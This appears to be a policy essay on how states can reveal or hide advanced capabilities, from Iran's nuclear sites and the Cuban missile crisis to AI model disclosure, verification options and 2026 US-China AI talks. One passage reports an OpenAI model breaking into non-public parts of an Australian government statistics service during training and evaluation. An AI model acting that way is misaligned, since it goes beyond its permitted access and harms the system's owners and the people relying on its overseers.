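Iran's nuclear programme shows how exposure can affect trust for many years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Western intelligence may already have known about it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls meant for more than 50,000.

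Iran had a legal defence for its silence, because the rules it had accepted required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the exposure led inspectors to look further, and some of what Iran told them was false. Iran denied testing centrifuges with uranium, then admitted it after the inspectors' samples suggested otherwise. It also acknowledged having worked on centrifuges for 18 years. After that, the IAEA could no longer assume that Iran had declared everything, and it tried to reconstruct the programme's whole history.

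The exposure also made Iran more open for a time. Iran agreed to stricter reporting rules in 2003, suspended enrichment later that year, and let inspectors visit at short notice until early 2006. In 2007 it announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule, although the IAEA insisted that Iran could not do so on its own.

Iran itself disclosed Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, in a letter to the IAEA dated 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders publicly accused Iran of building the plant in secret. American officials said they had been watching the site for years, and many observers concluded that Iran had written only because it had learned it was about to be caught.

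Iran got almost no credit for the letter. The IAEA reported in November that the late declaration had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared sites, and its governing board asked Iran to confirm that there were none. Two days after the board's request, Iran's cabinet approved plans for ten more enrichment plants. The case suggests that a declaration builds trust only if others believe the owner could have stayed silent, and that otherwise they see it as an admission of wrongdoing.

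Iran told the IAEA that it had built Fordow as a backup because of growing threats of military attack. If that is true, fear of a preventive attack led Iran to hide a plant whose discovery then made others more suspicious. Other governments responded to the exposures of Natanz and Fordow with negotiations, sanctions and sabotage, including the Stuxnet malware at Natanz, rather than quick military strikes. The United States bombed both sites in June 2025, almost 23 years after Natanz was exposed and almost 16 years after Fordow was.

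### Is a sudden revelation worse than steady disclosure?

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest evidence that suddenly discovering a hidden capability can raise the risk of attack. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Soviet officials had assured the Kennedy administration that they would send no offensive missiles there, so the photographs gave it little reason to believe further Soviet assurances. Kennedy's advisers expected some of the missiles to be ready soon, and many of them at first favoured an air strike.

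Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days and chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike. He later said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently. A rival that discovers a secret can therefore gain time to decide by keeping the discovery quiet. It loses that option if it learns the secret from a newspaper or an accident.

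Whether the sudden discovery of a project leaves time for diplomacy depends on how far the project has got. Suppose a project takes 12 months to reach the point where an attack can no longer undo it, negotiating a halt takes six months, and preparing an attack takes two.

| The rival learns of the project | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| By month 4 | Negotiate, then attack if the talks fail |
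| Between months 4 and 10 | Attack, but not wait for full negotiations first |
| After month 10 | Neither in time |

A revelation is most dangerous in the middle period, because the rival can still stop the project but has to act quickly. Steady disclosure from the start avoids this danger, and a revelation in month 11 may also avoid it because the rival can no longer stop the project. A government that hides a project is therefore relying on nobody finding it during the six-month middle period.

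Steady disclosure helps much less if the project moves quickly. If automated AI research shortened those 12 months to four, the rival would not have time for six months of talks even if it knew everything from the first day. Its chance to attack would last only two months. Disclosure might still calm a rival by showing that the project was weaker than it feared. But if the project was dangerous, disclosure would mostly give the rival a reason to act immediately.

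A rival that finds out too late to prevent an advance may also have more reason to attack if the advance is in AI than if it is a bomb. When a rival learns that an encryption weakness has been found, it can no longer prevent the discovery, and the sensible response is to change ciphers. But a model that automates research keeps producing better models, so a rival that missed its chance to stop the current lead may still want to stop the next one. If it thinks its position will only get worse, it may strike because it found out late.

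A revelation about one model can also undo old assurances about another. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a denial by American officials has lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance that a dangerous model exists from 30 percent to about 4 percent. A leak about a different model then convinces Beijing that those officials admit what they know only one time in five. Beijing should then discount the old denial, which raises its estimate to 26 percent. If its threshold for sabotage were 20 percent, sabotage would now look worthwhile, even though Beijing had learned nothing new about the model it feared.

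Sudden revelation is therefore more dangerous than steady disclosure mainly when the rival still has a little time to act and no longer believes what the capability's owner says. Both conditions held in Cuba. In the Iranian cases trust was also low, but there were years for sanctions and talks. The cryptography warnings damaged some trust too, but a country worried about its messages could start replacing its ciphers the same day.

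## Can a state reassure rivals without giving its lead away?

A state can show its rivals roughly how capable its best model is, or how much computing power it has, without losing much of its lead. It can't safely show them how its developers train models, and it will struggle to prove that it has no dangerous model.

This problem predates AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money, because the inspections that would prove their good faith also reveal other military information. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack the base.

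In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another could monitor it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay. But it must not teach the monitoring state so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack. If *m* is the probability of detecting a violation, an agreement needs

*m*₁ ≤ *m* ≤ *m*₂,

where *m*₁ is the least monitoring that deters cheating and *m*₂ is the most that is safe for the monitored state. If *m*₁ is greater than *m*₂, no agreement can work.

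Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's own spies and satellites would detect 40 percent of violations, and that deterring cheating requires detecting 75 percent. The agreement is worth 10 to the rival, and with what it knows now an attack would be worth 4. If inspections make an attack worth 1 more for every ten percentage points of detection they add, an attack is worth 7.5 at 75 percent detection, and the rival keeps the agreement. If they make it worth 3 more, an attack is worth as much as the agreement at 60 percent detection, so inspections can't safely reach the level needed to deter cheating.

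Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. So hidden arming alone is not enough to cause a war, although it seemed to be in Debs and Monteiro's game. The monitoring state must also be unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit what it sees.

They find this trade-off in three historical settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Similarly, most Cold War agreements covered weapons each side could monitor by itself. Governments controlled the weapons in all these cases, so they are weaker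 evidence about secrets that belong to companies.

A rival's skill at sabotage can make a state even less willing to open up. In 1998, after Iraq turned inspectors away, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) suggests that Saddam then expected limited strikes like these, rather than an invasion, as the likely response if he kept inspectors out. If this inference about Saddam's thinking is right, MAIM's threat of sabotage might encourage the secrecy that its supporters want to reduce.

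### Capability, methods and buildings

According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring has to be more intrusive if the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products. A trained AI model is all three. The danger of monitoring also depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with whatever is being monitored, and for AI models, what the inspector wants to see matters a great deal.

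Capability is the easiest thing to reveal. A rival can learn from a test score how good a model is but very little about how to build one, and the tester doesn't need the weights or the code. Hacking and code-breaking are exceptions, because a demonstration specific enough to convince a rival may also reveal which flaw to repair. A score on standard practice networks reveals less than a break-in at a real ministry, but it is also weaker evidence. Even with only the score, the rival learns that the capability is achievable.

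Training methods are the worst thing to reveal. A rival that learned exactly how a model was trained could use the methods to catch up, but might still not know how well the model performs. The only good reason to inspect methods is to check a limit on the methods themselves, such as one on automated AI research. Inspectors would then have to look at the developer's experiments, which it most wants to protect.

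Data-centre locations are already partly public, so the United States would lose little by publishing a list of its large sites, though China would probably give up more. A limit on data-centre size is the nearest AI equivalent of the interwar limit on warships, since each side could check much of it from space. Letting inspectors inside is riskier because they would see details of the power supply, cooling system and guards' routine that would help a saboteur. A size limit also would not cover a finished model running on a thousand chips in an ordinary building.

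Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose less risk to a country's security when it has a free press and civilian companies own the sites than when the government controls the news and the military runs the sites. American AI companies mostly fit the first description, but less so as the NSA and the Pentagon use their models more. The United States could therefore open up with less risk than China, which makes an equal exchange harder to negotiate.

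### Six ways to reveal more

| Option | What the rival learns | Why it would believe it | What it could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish capability levels but not methods | How strong the best internal model is | Anyone can check some results, such as proofs | The knowledge that something is possible |
| Disclose after a fixed delay | How strong the model was some months ago | Later releases confirm or contradict the record | Little, if the secret has lost its value by then |
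| Reports by outside evaluators | A tested estimate of capability and risk | The evaluators used the model and have a reputation to lose | Evaluators' files, and staff it could recruit |
| Private briefings between governments | Answers to its particular worries | Only if officials are well informed and have been honest before | Hints about secret programmes and intelligence sources |
| Declared limits on automated AI research | How fast the leader is willing to go | Hardly at all without inspections | Time to catch up, if only one side keeps the limit |
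| Release models sooner | What the model can do | It can test the model itself | The model, for attacks or for training a copy |

OpenAI and Anthropic already selectively publish some capability levels when they announce proofs from unreleased models. If a company promised to report its results on the same tests every three months, a rival could notice a missing result.

A fixed delay protects secrets but makes the information less useful. Suppose a rival learns how efficient a developer's algorithms were six months ago, but doesn't know whether efficiency is growing threefold or ninefold a year. The rival can infer only that the algorithms are now between 1.7 and 3 times as efficient as they were then. With a delay of one month, the range is only 1.1 to 1.2. Faster research therefore calls for shorter delays. It also makes shorter delays safer, because competitors catch up sooner. The developer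 should instead keep software flaws secret until the software's owners have repaired them.

Outside evaluators probably offer the best balance between reassurance and secrecy, and METR's work with internal models at four American companies shows that such evaluations are possible. But METR is American, so Beijing may not trust it much more than it trusts the US government. Beijing might trust METR's reports more if Chinese experts had chosen some of the tests, or if evaluators from a third country had taken part. Even then, the reports would not prove that a company had shown the evaluators its best model.

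Declared limits on automated research are the hardest for rivals to believe. When OpenAI reduced its work on Astra in August, a foreign observer could not have confirmed it from outside. A promise to use fewer AI agents would be even harder to confirm.

Releasing models sooner would be the most convincing option, because the rival could run its own tests. But the models that worry rivals most are the ones developers have the best reasons to hold back. If Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview to everyone to reassure Beijing, it would also have given Beijing a powerful hacking tool. A company can remove or restrict the dangerous abilities before release, as OpenAI did with Astra, but then outsiders can't measure those abilities.

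### What Washington and Beijing have set up

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the proposal excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue was part of that month's trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi then endorsed the regular talks and the reporting channel during Xi's state visit.

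The two governments use different names for their AI talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The difference may mean nothing, since Trump prefers the phrase "super intelligence", but an official couldn't tell from either name which models the talks cover.

According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent gave more detail in November, describing prompt warnings of serious incidents and exchanges about how to test advanced models before release, with no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher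 LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The most specific result was an understanding that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military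 AI*, 2026).

Some of this could apply to models that nobody sells. The military understanding concerns how a state uses AI, so it should cover secret models as well as products, though neither side can check. The exchanges on testing deal with models before release, but the governments have promised to share testing practices, not results. A rival could learn how American officials test for hacking ability without learning how any internal model scored.

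The incident channel is the most promising part, because Bessent's description covers each country's models without limiting them to released ones. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. If the service had been Chinese, an early warning from Washington might have kept Chinese officials from treating the intrusion as an American attack. Washington could have sent one only if OpenAI had told it in time. A useful warning also gives away some information about capability, since Washington would have had to admit that an unreleased American model could break into a government system.

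### Britain's proposed compact

Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

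That warning is about work inside developers, where disclosure and independent checks could both apply, but the countries have yet to negotiate whether they would. They would have to decide whether "risks" include those of models a company never intends to release, since rivals would learn almost nothing new from a compact that covered only products. They would also have to decide who may check those risks. Britain's AI Security Institute would still depend on American companies for access.

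### Making military AI look different

Jane Vaynman returned to the trade-off with the political scientist Tristan Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. They apply the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

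Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, and both sectors depend on it so heavily that any inspection would expose military and commercial secrets. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examines a general-purpose model's algorithms and training data could learn about almost everything the country uses the model for.

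One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI itself. Armed forces could use special chips, separate networks or digital watermarks that civilian systems lack. Policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

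In what Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies would set rules that others would have to follow to get advanced military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of a market. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if the United States had stayed out of it.

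The proposal would help most with fears about weapons. It would help much less with fears about a model that speeds up a company's research, since that model is civilian and would carry no mark. A government could also secretly run an unmarked copy. Vaynman and Volpe assume that companies will keep publicising breakthroughs for commercial reasons. Companies did publicise the mathematical results of autumn 2026, but they and officials kept the encryption weaknesses quiet for months.

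### Promises in place of threats

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes the fullest case for reassurance as an alternative to MAIM. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would make this promise official doctrine, be more open about its intentions and avoid using new AI capabilities to dominate other countries. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and sees the promises as a base for further measures.

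He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough leaves a rival helpless. If he is right, a rival can safely wait to see whether the other side keeps its word. Hidden automated research is the main problem for this argument, because it could turn gradual progress inside a company into a sudden jump for everyone outside.

Mazarr's strategy centres on resilience, which means making a first strike so unlikely to succeed that nobody tries one. One advantage is that it doesn't depend on trust. But the measures he lists include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, and a rival can't easily tell a site hidden for protection from one hidden for a secret project. Iran said it built Fordow as a protected backup, but this reassured few governments. Backup copies, spare capacity and better network security would protect a developer without creating this ambiguity.

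Karl Mueller sees the same conflict in another chapter of the RAND volume. He mentions deliberately leaving American AI sites open to attack to reassure rivals, but points out that a country can't maximise both protection and vulnerability. He also warns that when a state's actions don't match its words, rivals go by the actions. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. By Mueller's reasoning, Beijing will have given those restrictions more weight than talk of guardrails.

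One of Mueller's recommendations is that a leading country whose rival is already nervous should not exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. Following this advice would require the country to give up almost nothing. But AI companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and governments have limited influence over what they say.

### Proof, lies and catching up

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by having it solve a hard problem, but it can't prove in the same way that it has no such model, because software is easy to copy and hide, and an evaluator may have seen only a weaker version. Yet a nervous rival wants to hear that the leader has nothing that can, for example, disable its air defences. Published test results therefore help a rival that underestimates the leader more than one that fears a secret model. To reassure a rival with that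 fear, the leader would need checks on how its computing is used, or evaluators with access to every important model.

Leaders may also lie. Suppose a government would gain 20 by hiding a model and lose 50 if caught. It does better to tell the truth once the chance of being caught exceeds 40 percent, so the checks can be far from perfect. But if the hidden model is worth 200, a loss of 50 won't deter the lie even if exposure is certain. Vaynman and Volpe similarly argue that their cartel can work only if a secret advantage would be limited and short-lived. Disclosure therefore becomes less believable as the possible lead grows, which is also when a rival has more to fear.

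The most influential objection in Washington is that China would use American openness to catch up. Trump has resisted slowing AI development for that reason, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Bessent doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

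How much of its lead a state gives up to reassure a rival depends on what it reveals. Suppose each month of lead is worth 10 units to the leader and an attack would do it 500 units of harm. If publishing capability levels lets the rival catch up by one month, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points. If publishing training methods gives away six months, the chance has to fall by more than 12 points, and publishing methods does little to reassure anyone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested a limited exchange of non-sensitive technical information as a first step. This kind of exchange would give up even less of the lead than publishing capability levels, but it would also reassure Beijing less, since it need not include anything about the models that American companies keep to themselves.
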